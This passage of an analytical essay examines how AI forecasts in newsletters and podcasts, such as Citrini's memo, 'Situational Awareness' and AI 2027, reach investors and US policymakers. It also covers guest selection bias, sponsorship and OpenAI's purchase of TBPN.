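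His argument about speed is more important. AI might improve itself quickly, but companies adopt technology along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Replacing white-collar workers on the memo's scale would also take vastly more computing power. That demand would raise the price of computing, and employers would keep people for tasks that cost more to run on a computer. Van Geelen and Shah's spiral has no such limit. How much this limit would slow the replacement of workers depends on how fast the cost of AI falls, and in the memo that cost keeps falling.

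Flight also disputed the predicted collapse in spending. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall and profits rise, and somebody spends the profits, invests them or pays tax on them. For demand to collapse, wages would have to vanish and the owners of capital would have to leave their gains idle. Armstrong and the economist Tyler Cowen made similar objections. Cowen asked where AI companies' revenue would come from if hardly anyone could afford to buy anything.

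This seems right about total output, but many workers could still do badly while output grows. Paul Kedrosky, a technology investor, pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of British industrialisation when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, told Armstrong that he thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. So Flight's reply doesn't rule out a weaker, less dramatic version of the memo, in which pay stagnates but there is no spiral.

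### "Situational Awareness" and its author's fund

Money moved more slowly but in larger amounts after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He released it with a four-hour interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a show he had earlier supported. Aschenbrenner argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also forecast that the biggest computing clusters companies would have to build would cost tens of billions of dollars by about 2026 and more than a trillion by 2030, when a single cluster might use over a fifth of US electricity production.

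Readers who accepted those figures could see an investment opportunity in them even if they didn't care about takeover scenarios, because somebody would have to supply the chips, the buildings and above all the power.

Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm based on this view. He discussed the firm in the interview, and the essay's website named its first backers: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They committed their money before the essay or the podcast was public, so neither can have been the reason they invested. Private contact came before publication here, as it often seems to among AI researchers.

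The fund, also called Situational Awareness, grew quickly. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 returned about 6%. It held shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies and a stake in Anthropic, and planned smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. The essay may have attracted some of the later investors, but the early returns or the names of the first backers may have done so too, and nobody outside the firm can say how much each contributed.

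Larger totals for the fund sometimes circulate, and their source matters. Managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must report their holdings to the regulator every quarter. These reports leave out private companies and bets against shares, and they count an option at the full value of the shares it covers. A fund that pays $10 million for options on $200 million of shares can therefore report $200 million. The reported total can be far from the amount clients have invested in the fund.

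"Situational Awareness" could easily be both analysis and an advertisement for Aschenbrenner's fund. It informed investors to the extent that it contained claims they could check and use without giving him any money. For example, anyone could compare its projections of the cost and power demand of computing clusters with companies' spending plans, and buy shares in a power producer. The essay also advertised the fund to the extent that it persuaded people of something they couldn't check, namely that Aschenbrenner saw the future more clearly than other people and should manage their savings.

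Owning a fund gives a forecaster mixed incentives. Aschenbrenner loses money if he is wrong about chips and power, while most podcast guests risk less. But fund managers also earn fees on the money they manage. At 2% a year, a common rate in the industry though not necessarily his, a $1.5 billion fund brings in $30 million a year whether or not the forecasts come true. And if an essay persuades enough people to buy what its author already owns, the price rises for a while even if the essay is wrong.

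Aschenbrenner's 47% gain between January and June 2025 is weak evidence about the forecast for 2027. Shares in power and chip companies rise when technology companies spend heavily on data centres, even if the spending later proves to be a mistake. Half a year is also a very short period to judge by. The gain shows that he owned the right shares in those months, and perhaps that he understood earlier than most investors how much the industry would build.

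### Paid notes on chips and power

Most financial writing about AI is much less dramatic than either case. SemiAnalysis, which Dylan Patel started as a newsletter about chips, sells investment firms detailed estimates of chip production and data centre construction. Citrini's paid notes are mainly about suppliers. In July 2024 it argued that optical parts, which carry data between chips as light, would be among the next products to benefit from AI, and a few weeks later it predicted a shortage of them. Most of their makers were trading near one-year lows at the time. In March 2026 Citrini reported that its list of connectivity shares had more than tripled in value since then, and advised readers to consider taking profits on some of the early picks.

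Another note, from April 2026, covered electrical transformers. Four Korean manufacturers had $23.9 billion in unfilled orders, enough for five or six years of work, and Citrini had been recommending companies in that supply chain since 2023.

These forecasts are also about AI, but they concern order books and prices over a year or two, so subscribers find out fairly soon whether they were right. Citrini reported its own record and has every reason to recall its winners, although it acknowledged in the March note that a related list had lagged that year. Judging the record properly would require comparing every list Citrini has published, with dates, against a broad index of technology shares over the same periods.

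A fund manager who reads such notes may be learning something useful about the AI industry, so it would be strange to count this as evidence that newsletters mislead the people who fund AI. But the two kinds of writing share an audience, and van Geelen could reach Wall Street with a piece of fiction partly because his notes on duller subjects had made readers money.

### Profits before proof

A trader can profit from a forecast for 2028 before anyone knows whether it was right. American Express closed at $346.18 on the Friday before the memo and at $321.24 on the following Monday. Anyone who sold borrowed shares near the first price and bought them back at the second made almost $25 a share, before costs, and would keep the money even if unemployment in June 2028 turned out to be 4%.

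That trader didn't have to believe the memo, only to expect that other people would read it, or read about it, and sell. Some of those people may have been guessing about one another in the same way, so a fall in prices after a vivid forecast is poor evidence that investors found the forecast likely. *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, by the economist Paul Krugman, compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Unlike the play's listeners, though, investors could make money by reacting before others did.

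Falling share prices can also harm the economy. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% drop in shares, sustained through the second quarter of 2026, would take about half a percentage point off US growth. A forecast of economic trouble that caused such a drop would help bring about some of that trouble. The fall after the Citrini memo was only 1% and had mostly reversed by Tuesday evening.

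The money also affects which forecasts are worth publishing. Citrini promises subscribers that they will "never have to ask 'what's the trade?'" Investors can trade immediately on a story in which agents stop using DoorDash in early 2027. A fund manager can do almost nothing with Toby Ord's 80% range for transformative AI, from 3 to 100 years away, even if it is the better forecast. A newsletter that is wrong about optical parts will eventually suffer for its subscribers' losses, because they can see the share price within months. Losses offer much less protection against a bad story about 2028, which can earn its authors attention and new subscribers two years before anyone can show that it was wrong.

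## How podcasts and newsletters reach policymakers

There is less evidence of influence on policymakers than on investors. Share prices can move within a day of a frightening memo, but an official who reads one may do nothing for years, or may act and give a different reason. Most of the evidence comes from what officials have said about their own reading and from the careers of a few people who moved from writing or podcasting into government. Nearly all of it is from Washington.

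### What Vance read

In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist with a weekly podcast, interviewed US vice president JD Vance at the American embassy in Rome, mostly about immigration, trade and Catholicism (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Near the end, Douthat mentioned that his previous guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom" and asked how much Vance worried about AI. That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave many interviews about *AI 2027* that spring.

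Vance replied that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" but "didn't listen to that podcast". In the machine-made transcript, the next remark, that anyone who read the paper "got the gist", looks like Vance's, but the fuller text that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #117* attributes it to Douthat. Vance never named the paper, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo had gone on the show to discuss.

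In the best-documented case of a senior official reading one of these forecasts, he read *AI 2027*, a free scenario on a website, and didn't listen to the podcast. He didn't say how he found the scenario. An aide may have given it to him, or he may have seen it on X. Podcasts could still have helped indirectly, since the scenario came out alongside a long interview on Patel's show.

Vance also missed a correction Kokotajlo had made a week earlier. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo called the story "just one particular scenario" and said his guess was now more like 2028 than 2027.

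Vice President Vance endorsed very little of what he had read. Kokotajlo expected AI to automate software engineering in early 2027, then AI research, then nearly everything else, including plumbing. Vance expected AI to make most workers more productive, as he said cash machines had done for bank tellers, and he thought truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages. He agreed when Douthat suggested that this implied a relatively slow pace of change.

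His own worries were mostly about chatbots and cybersecurity. He feared that teenagers would prefer chatbots to people, and would then neither date nor marry, and he imagined waking up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account was safe. He said he was "worried about this stuff" just before he brought up the paper, so he may have had some of its contents in mind too. But he gave no date for superhuman AI and didn't say that AI systems might seize power. Douthat had asked him about harms "not even on the apocalyptic scale", though, so his not mentioning a takeover wasn't a rejection of the idea.

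Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Mowshowitz found this answer better than he had expected and thought Vance was taking the situation seriously. That seems right, but the answer is poor evidence that *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind. A race with China drives the scenario's plot, but American officials had been treating new technology as a contest with China for about a decade, so an official who had never heard of Kokotajlo could have given the same answer.

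A better test is whether Vance's position changed afterwards. Three months before the interview, he criticised heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris (Fortune, 2025). In Rome he hoped that the Church would provide moral leadership on AI, and a year later he called Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject "very profound" (Political Wire, 2026). Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) describes his appearance on a Christian podcast that September, where he objected to a funeral for a retired AI model and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". These remarks reflect the worries about human relationships that he had in Rome and show no sign of Kokotajlo's forecast dates or of an AI takeover.

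Mowshowitz drew a more hopeful lesson for writers, that "you'd be surprised who might read it". He also reported that Ivanka Trump had read Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", although she held no government post. Commenting on both cases, Patrick McKenzie, another online writer, pointed out that politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, so a long essay should be compared with whatever they would have read or watched instead, perhaps a cable news guest. An official who reads *AI 2027* sceptically could well be better informed than one who reads nothing about AI.

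Vance is only one official, and podcasts may not be his main source of news. In an interview with UnHerd (2025) a month before the one in Rome, he described social media as "a way to stay in touch", but said he spent much less time on X than six months earlier. A survey of legislative staff would cover many more people, but as with AI company staff, researchers would have to ask them where they got their forecasts, not just which media they use.

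### Dean Ball's route to the White House

Hiring a forecaster is a bigger commitment for officials than reading a forecast. The White House did something close to that when it hired Dean Ball, though he was known more for his views on policy than for predicting dates.

Ball had spent about ten years at think tanks and similar organizations. According to Executive Gov, he spent more than six of those years at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. In January 2024 he started *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter about AI policy. He has called the move risky and said it cut his pay immediately, though he had some support. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he was a board member, the newsletter began with a grant to write a column on AI.

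He became better known that year by criticising SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution* and disagreed with him about the bill, noticed that he softened his criticism as legislators amended it.

In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Ball explained how he got the White House job. A week or two after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Ball published a post setting out what he thought the government should do about AI. It did fairly well, and some people who were about to join the administration got in touch. Then, through "a lot of different social interactions", he met Michael Kratsios, Trump's pick to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ball had never applied for a job, but Kratsios asked whether he would like to come into government, and he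 said "sure".

It then took months to find a way to employ him, because the office has a small budget and borrows many of its staff from universities, nonprofits and other parts of government. He started in April 2025.

Ball's account is decent evidence that the newsletter helped, since people with jobs to fill contacted him soon after he published a post. But he told the story himself, and the "social interactions" he mentions could be anything from a conference to a dinner with a mutual friend. We also don't know how much of the newsletter Kratsios had read. News reports on the appointment don't help much either, because such reports usually list a person's employers, whatever got them the job. MeriTalk listed Ball's positions at two research centres, Mercatus and Hoover, without mentioning the newsletter, while FedScoop mentioned his blog as well as Mercatus.

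Once Ball was in the administration, his earlier writing probably mattered a great deal. Kratsios had asked him to lead the drafting of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. Ball told Labenz that anyone taking a policy job should arrive with nearly finished ideas, because there would be no time to develop new ones. In a *Scaling Laws* episode recorded on his last day in the job, he said he sometimes had only 20 minutes, or an hour, to think through a complicated question (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He added that few people are in the room, so someone who knows a subject well may be the best expert there.

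If that is typical, a government that hires a newsletter writer gets much, but not all, of what is already in the newsletter. Ball stressed that a White House adviser carries out the president's wishes and must keep to positions that the president's senior staff have agreed. He couldn't try out ideas in public as he had on *Hyperdimensional*, and he missed that. He left after four months. *Know Thyself*, his farewell post on *Hyperdimensional* of 11 August 2025, explains that he doubted he was the best person to put the plan into practice, thought he could do more from outside, and was expecting his first child with his wife. He joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and went back to writing every week.

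Ball is a useful test of whether these media spread only alarm, because he takes powerful AI seriously but opposes most plans to regulate it. Rob Wiblin introduced him on the 80,000 Hours podcast as "very sceptical" of most AI governance proposals so far. The Action Plan partly reflects this mix of views. Labenz called it "broadly accelerationist" and noted its framing around beating China, but it also recommended investing in testing AI systems and in research on how they work internally.

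In 2026 Dean Ball changed jobs again, announcing on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining the company. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* gives his start date as 6 July. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he leads a new team called Strategic Futures, which works on OpenAI's policy positions and internal governance.

Within weeks, Ball was quarrelling publicly with his former colleagues. He had predicted on X that the administration would eventually make it legally risky for American companies to use Chinese models, and had called this "their best strategy". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him AI's "supreme village idiot". David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect his new employer from competition.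 Ball said he wasn't recommending the policy. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* describes the exchange, which suggests that having written an administration's policy doesn't guarantee a friendly hearing from it later.

### A podcast host in office

Sacks was already a host of *All-In* when Trump named him the incoming administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. He kept appearing on the show while he held the job. On 23 July 2025, Trump presented the Action Plan and signed three executive orders on AI at a Washington event hosted by *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with lawmakers.

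That event is good evidence that the hosts were close to the administration. But Ball and his colleagues had already finished the plan, so nothing anyone said on stage could have changed it. If *All-In* influenced the plan's contents, it did so earlier, most likely through Sacks.

Sacks had views and could act on them. In May 2025 he celebrated the end of a Biden administration rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips, arguing that American companies had to be free to compete with China abroad. He cited a Malaysian project that planned to use Chinese chips. Mowshowitz attacked this argument at length. The project involved only 3,000 Huawei chips, and he estimated that equivalent hardware would cost about $14 million, or roughly 1% of what Malaysia was then spending each month on AI chips from Taiwan and the United States. A Malaysian official's office soon withdrew her remarks about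 Huawei.

Mowshowitz seems to have had the stronger argument, at least about Malaysia, but the export rule was still gone. His newsletter is one of the most thorough sources on AI in any medium, but a widely read writer has much less power over chip exports than a podcast host who works in the White House.

Sacks and Ball both opposed heavy regulation, and both had more direct influence on American policy than Kokotajlo did. They were the two people who went from podcasts and newsletters into the White House, so their views are some evidence against the worry that these media make policymakers preoccupied with AI takeover. But the administration probably picked people who already agreed with it, and a different president could hire newsletter writers who want much stricter rules.

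### London and Brussels

There is much less evidence from Europe. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials negotiating the current EU budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". Mowshowitz quoted this in the same issue as the Vance interview and complained that her main response seemed to be a flexible budget. The quotation shows that short timelines had reached the top of the Commission, but not how they got there. They may have come through a podcast, briefings by officials, meetings with the heads of AI companies or newspaper articles.

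A commentary from London Business School credits Vice President Vance's Paris speech with influencing the British government, which announced within days that it would rename its AI Safety Institute and focus it on security risks. The timing fits, though ministers may already have been planning the change. If the speech did prompt it, Vance influenced British policy without needing a podcast.

### Submissions, agencies and private messages

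Officials also hear from many people whose job is to influence them. When the White House asked for public input on the Action Plan, AI companies sent formal responses. In *AI Action Plan RFI, California's AI Policy Working Group Report*, Allen and Hill discussed the companies' comments on export controls and governance. A company that submits a paragraph on export controls can hope to see something like it in the final plan, which few podcast guests could expect.

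Other government agencies also have to approve documents, and Ball told The Ringer (2026) that much of his work had consisted of "shepherding" documents through that process. People also wrote to him directly by email, Signal and WhatsApp. At any given time he had 30 or 40 unread messages, some from people he had known in high school and hadn't spoken to for nearly two decades.

These routes surely matter more than any podcast for the wording of a policy, but they may matter less for beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Officials lack the inside information that AI company staff have. Ball said that even after working at the White House he didn't know "tremendously more" than Labenz about what goes on inside the leading AI companies. Formal rules also limited how he could ask companies for non-public information. An adviser in that position has good reason to listen when the head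 of an AI company talks for three hours on a podcast. The executive may exaggerate, but so may a lobbyist in a private meeting, and outsiders can at least check and criticise what someone says on a podcast.

Timing also favours long essays and interviews over briefings. If officials are too busy to form new views in office, their beliefs about AI probably come from what they read and heard beforehand.

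### Did the media give these people influence?

The same evidence could mean that podcasts and newsletters merely show who already has influence, since hosts invite powerful people and powerful people start shows. Sacks was an early PayPal executive, a wealthy investor and a fundraiser for Trump, and he could have become an adviser without recording an episode. Ball had worked at several think tanks of the kind Republican administrations often hire from, and he met Kratsios socially. Vance was already vice president when Douthat interviewed him, and Axios attributes part of Vance's rise to his connections in Silicon Valley.

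This is convincing in Sacks's case. His podcast made him better known, but he also had money and political friends, and nobody can say which of these got him the job.

It is less convincing about Ball, because his newsletter came before the job title that made him look like an established AI expert. By his own account, his research background was in state and local policy, and his career before the newsletter was mostly in management. He started *Hyperdimensional* in January 2024. When he joined the White House in April 2025, FedScoop reported that he had been a research fellow at Mercatus for the past year, so the fellowship began a few months after the newsletter and may have been partly a result of it. Labenz, a friendly host who had booked him five times, described him as going from newcomer to the highest levels of influence "in as little as a year". Ten years at think tanks gave Ball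 contacts and probably made him easier to hire, but they don't explain why anyone wanted him for AI in particular.

Whether Ball's newsletter shaped the Action Plan itself is a separate question. Readers could partly answer it by checking whether each of the plan's recommendations appears in his November 2024 post, in the companies' submissions or in earlier think tank reports. Recommendations that appear only in the post and the plan would be good evidence that a newsletter changed federal policy. If nearly everything in the plan also appears in the submissions, the White House may already have wanted those policies and hired Ball because he could write them up well.

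## How hosts choose guests, and who pays the hosts

Influential people often ask to be on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and he usually turns them down. In the question-and-answer episode with Douglas and Bricken, Patel said his main test is whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything a person has written, going through their old interviews and asking other people about their research. Preparing for many important people would be dull, and he wants to enjoy that time and learn something he can use in later episodes.

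He also thinks famous names do little for the show's growth. His most popular guests are the historian Sarah Paine and the geneticist David Reich, then Nadella and Zuckerberg, then people such as Douglas, Bricken and Aschenbrenner, and then the heads of AI labs. He said it is very hard to guess who the next Paine will be, so he may as well interview people he would enjoy reading.

Fame seems to have mattered more for his income. Patel first realised the podcast could be a business while selling advertisements for the Zuckerberg episode. After he recorded it, his business account was 23 cents overdrawn. He also credits YouTube Shorts (brief vertical clips) with at least half of the show's growth. That gives him a reason to like guests who can say something striking in a few seconds, although he didn't mention this as a test for choosing them.

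Other hosts seem to have said less in public about how they choose guests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025* (2025), Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind claimed the record for most appearances and suggested that he should have a regular slot. The host, Nathan Labenz, joked that the only obstacle was Kilpatrick's schedule. Apparently, a good guest from an important company can come back whenever he likes.

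Some bookings start with the guest's employer. Richard Edelman, who runs the public relations firm Edelman, asked a technology publicist how companies use these shows. The publicist recommended Lex Fridman's podcast for reaching engineers and "tech intellectuals", and said he places executives on Tim Ferriss's show to reach entrepreneurs or launch a product. Hosts can refuse these pitches, as Patel does, but if they accept most of them, their guest lists will partly reflect which companies employ publicists.

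### Which tests favour bold forecasters

Patel's reading test has no obvious bias towards early dates, since a historian of war can pass it, but it does favour people who have written a lot about AI. As AI Impacts argued, people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. An economist who expects slow change may have spent the past ten years writing about trade. Patel might find the economist just as interesting, but he would have less of their writing on AI to read and less reason to think of inviting them to discuss it.

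Hosts also prefer guests who can speak freely. Patel (2026) was drawn to his three guests in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* partly because they worked at "somewhat open-ish labs and companies" and could say things on the record. This preference excludes many people with the best information, because the most advanced labs are secretive. People who have left a lab can usually talk more freely than those who stayed, and Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both left OpenAI. If people alarmed about AI are more likely to resign, the preference will favour alarmed guests even though it isn't based on their forecasts.

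Guests don't seem to need to sound good on air. Gwern Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* explains that the essayist didn't want any audio or video of the 2024 conversation published, so the public episode is a re-enactment. Few hosts would go to so much trouble for a guest listeners couldn't hear, so Patel must have wanted Branwen's ideas.

Patel also likes disagreement. Soon after his interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*, he gave a full episode to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In the episode notes, he advertised it as "a totally different scenario" from the earlier one. This approach gets people who expect AGI late onto the show, but it favours guests who offer the sharpest contrast over those who expect something in between.

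### The arithmetic of a guest list

Whatever the tests are, their effect on the average forecast has a simple formula:

average among guests = average in the pool + Cov(w, x) / E[w]

The pool is everyone the hosts could sensibly invite. For each person in it, x is the year in which they expect advanced AI and w is their chance of an invitation. E[w] is the average of w across the pool. The covariance, Cov(w, x), measures how much w and x rise and fall together, and it is negative if people who expect advanced AI earlier are more likely to get invitations.

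Each person counts towards the guests' average in proportion to w, so that average is E[wx]/E[w]. By definition, Cov(w, x) = E[wx] − E[w]E[x], so E[wx] = E[w]E[x] + Cov(w, x). Dividing both sides by E[w] gives the formula.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 people, 20 expect advanced AI in 2028 and 80 expect it in 2040, so the average forecast is 2037.6. If hosts invite 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, six guests say 2028 and eight say 2040, and the guests' average forecast is 2034.9. In the formula, E[w] is 0.14 and the covariance is −0.384, so the shift is −0.384/0.14, or about −2.7 years.

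A listener may not notice 2.7 years, but the mix of opinions changes a lot. One person in five expects 2028 in the pool, compared with three in seven among the guests. Here is the same pool with other preferences:

| Chance of invitation, 2028 group relative to 2040 group | Share of guests who say 2028 | Average among guests |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8% | 2039.1 |
| Equal | 20% | 2037.6 |
| 3 times | 43% | 2034.9 |
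| 4 times | 50% | 2034.0 |
| 10 times | 71% | 2031.4 |

This can happen without any host intending it. Suppose hosts pay no attention to forecast dates, invite only people who have published a book or long essay about the future of AI, and choose among them at random. If 60% of the 2028 group have published one and only 20% of the 2040 group have, a member of the first group is again three times as likely to appear as a member of the second.

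Hosts who try to balance their guest list can skew it even more. The pool has four late forecasters for every early one, so a host who follows every early forecaster with a late one ends up with half the guests saying 2028, as in the four-times row of the table. Equal time helps listeners who want to learn the arguments on each side, but it is a poor guide to how many experts hold each view.

The formula measures bias toward early dates, though, and a bold forecast can be early or late. Suppose that in another invented pool, 10 people expect 2027, 80 expect 2037 and 10 expect 2047. If people at both ends are three times as likely to be invited as those in the middle, the guests' average is still 2037, and a check for early bias would find nothing. But people with extreme dates make up 43% of the guests, compared with 20% of the pool. To detect this, x should be each person's distance from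 the pool's average, which averages 2 years in the pool and 4.3 years among the guests.

For real shows, the respondents to a large survey of AI researchers might serve as the pool of possible guests, if they let someone match their names to guest lists. Without that pool for comparison, a list of guests who forecast early dates is very weak evidence that hosts favour such forecasters, since most of the people worth inviting may expect early dates too.

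### Friends, backers and investments

Patel knows many of his guests well. He called the three researchers on his September 2026 panel his friends, and had earlier described a loop in which a good podcast lets him meet AI researchers, who become friends and teach him things that make the podcast better. When Bricken said he would be excited to hear many more people on the show, Patel asked for recommendations. Patel may therefore find guests as well as ideas through the group chat he shares with Bricken and Douglas.

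A host who learns about AI from people at Anthropic will probably ask better technical questions than one who relies on press releases, and will also tend to hear about the people Anthropic's staff admire. If those people expect powerful AI sooner than the wider pool does, friendship alone could produce the negative covariance.

The forecaster Aschenbrenner had helped to keep the podcast going in its early days. Patel said that when he had a couple of hundred listeners and continuing made no sense, he carried on partly because of support from Anil Varanasi and from a foundation that Aschenbrenner then ran. Gratitude may have played a part in Aschenbrenner's long interview in 2024, but he would have passed Patel's usual tests anyway, because he had a long, original argument to discuss and became one of the show's more popular guests.

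Patel has also invested in guests' companies. Erdil and Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, and according to the notes to their episode, Patel is an angel investor in it (someone who puts personal money into a young company). A later episode featured Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, and the show notes on Anghami's *AGI is still 30 years away* page contain the same disclosure about MatX.

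According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company's other backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison, who had all backed Aschenbrenner's fund as well. They therefore funded one forecaster known for a 2027 timeline and two known for a 2045 timeline, which suggests that investors don't need to share a founder's timeline. Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch were also backers. Abramovitch later objected to including Patel in Manifund's ranking of AI safety YouTubers, even though both had invested in the company.

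Patel's investment in Mechanize doesn't fit the worry about early dates, because it gave him a stake in the success of two people who forecast unusually late ones. It did give him a reason to go easy on the question of whether automating everyone's job is a good idea. Mechanize's own pitch cited the roughly $60 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide. Listeners who read the disclosure can allow for his stake, but people who hear a clip or a friend's summary won't see the disclosure.

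### Advertisers and grants

Many of the advertisers on Patel's show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, sell AI or sell to companies that build it. Sponsors named in the show notes have included Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Crusoe, which runs data centres. In September 2026 they included xAI's Grok Bot, an agent that does office tasks. These companies gain if listeners believe that AI is already useful and will soon become more useful. None of them has an obvious interest in spreading stories about AI takeover.

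Advertising doesn't appear to have kept sponsors' competitors off the show. xAI's Grok Bot sponsored *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with a researcher at OpenAI, one of xAI's main rivals. The trading firm Jane Street also sponsored the episode and used its advertisement to announce a debate on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, with Kokotajlo and Erdil on the panel.

In the advertisement for his September panel, Patel says Grok Bot reads the transcript of each rough cut, suggests edits and picks clips for him to review. Short clips bring in a large part of his audience, so an xAI product helps determine which moments from an interview with an OpenAI researcher most people see, although Patel makes the final choice. The advertisement may exaggerate how much the agent does.

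Sometimes a sponsor's product is a forecast. In an April 2025 episode, the hosts of TBPN (2025) quoted 71% odds from the betting site Polymarket that a company's chief executive would be out that month, and mentioned that Polymarket sponsored the show. The odds may have been good, but the hosts had a commercial reason to quote Polymarket rather than another source.

Older publishers have similar difficulties. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, hosts the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, whose feed links to the sponsored section of the magazine's website. *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026) reported in October that the show had caused friction at the magazine.

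Funders who worry about AI also pay for media. Manifund supports AI safety videos, and the podcast Hear This Idea runs *Amplify creative grants*, which offers $500 to $10,000 for podcasts and other creative work. Recipients can spend the money on a microphone, an editor or their own time. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit, so it depends on donors who like its mission.

The FTX Future Fund was much bigger. It spent money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, on projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Aschenbrenner worked there and co-wrote *The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022), which announced that the fund would give independent grantmakers budgets of typically $250,000 to a few million dollars each. The Future Fund may be the foundation that Patel thanked, but he didn't name it.

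By the middle of that year the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). It put $900,000 towards prizes for blogs that encouraged public discussion of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. That money plausibly helped writers who take AI takeover seriously. But the fund also gave $2 million to launch a forecasting centre and up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat its survey of AI researchers. Those grants supported the kind of cautious, numerical forecast that podcasts might neglect.

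Advertisers want listeners excited, and safety funders want them concerned about AI's dangers. Forecasts of very powerful AI suit both, so a forecaster who thinks AI will be a fairly ordinary technology for the next forty years is less useful to either. That could influence which shows survive even if no funder ever asks for a particular guest.

### OpenAI buys TBPN

OpenAI went beyond advertising in April 2026, when it bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network. John Coogan and Jordi Hays started the show in October 2024 as a weekly podcast called *Technology Brothers*, and in March 2025 they began broadcasting live for three hours every weekday. Both had founded companies, and neither came from journalism. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes friendly interviews, industry gossip and a giant gong the hosts bang to celebrate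 funding rounds.

TBPN's audience was small but included many founders, investors and executives. The show had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, and The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026) gives an average of around 70,000 viewers per episode. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had all been guests.

TBPN had 11 employees, was profitable and made about $5 million from advertising in 2025. Google's Gemini division was among its sponsors. Two reports citing *The Wall Street Journal* give different figures for TBPN's 2026 revenue. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* reports that the company was hiring an executive to help triple revenue to $15 million, while The Next Web reports that it was on track to exceed $30 million. The lower figure may be an older target.

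The companies didn't disclose a price, but the *Financial Times* reported one in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If it was $200 million, OpenAI paid 40 times TBPN's revenue for the previous year, or almost $2,900 for each regular viewer. OpenAI then planned to wind down the advertising business, so it is very unlikely to have bought the show for its revenue. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, argued that the deal wasn't "totally crazy" and could help a company that had struggled with its public image for over a year. The price is also decent evidence that OpenAI's managers believe this kind of show reaches influential people. They could be wrong, but they had access to TBPN's audience figures and a lot of money at stake.

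Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the purchase of TBPN, promised that the show would run its own programming, choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. OpenAI said it was "explicitly protecting" this independence as part of the agreement. In the same message, Simo said she looked forward to using the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who became known for handling scandals for the Clinton administration.

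Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live, and Altman posted that he didn't expect them to go any easier on OpenAI. Nobody can approve each sentence of a live broadcast in advance, but hosts can still be influenced by who employs them when they decide whom to invite and which story to lead with. These hosts also help with their employer's marketing. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, and the two had known each other for about 13 years.

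Critics disagreed about what OpenAI had changed. In the agency report that the Malay Mail carried, Kantrowitz called the deal a mistake because viewers would now treat everything on TBPN as OpenAI marketing. The historian Margaret O'Mara made a similar point to NPR and compared the purchase to *Future*, a website that Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2021. The firm closed the site 18 months later, after traffic collapsed and staff left, according to the newsletter Memorandum. In April 2025 the firm tried again by buying a podcast network, Turpentine.

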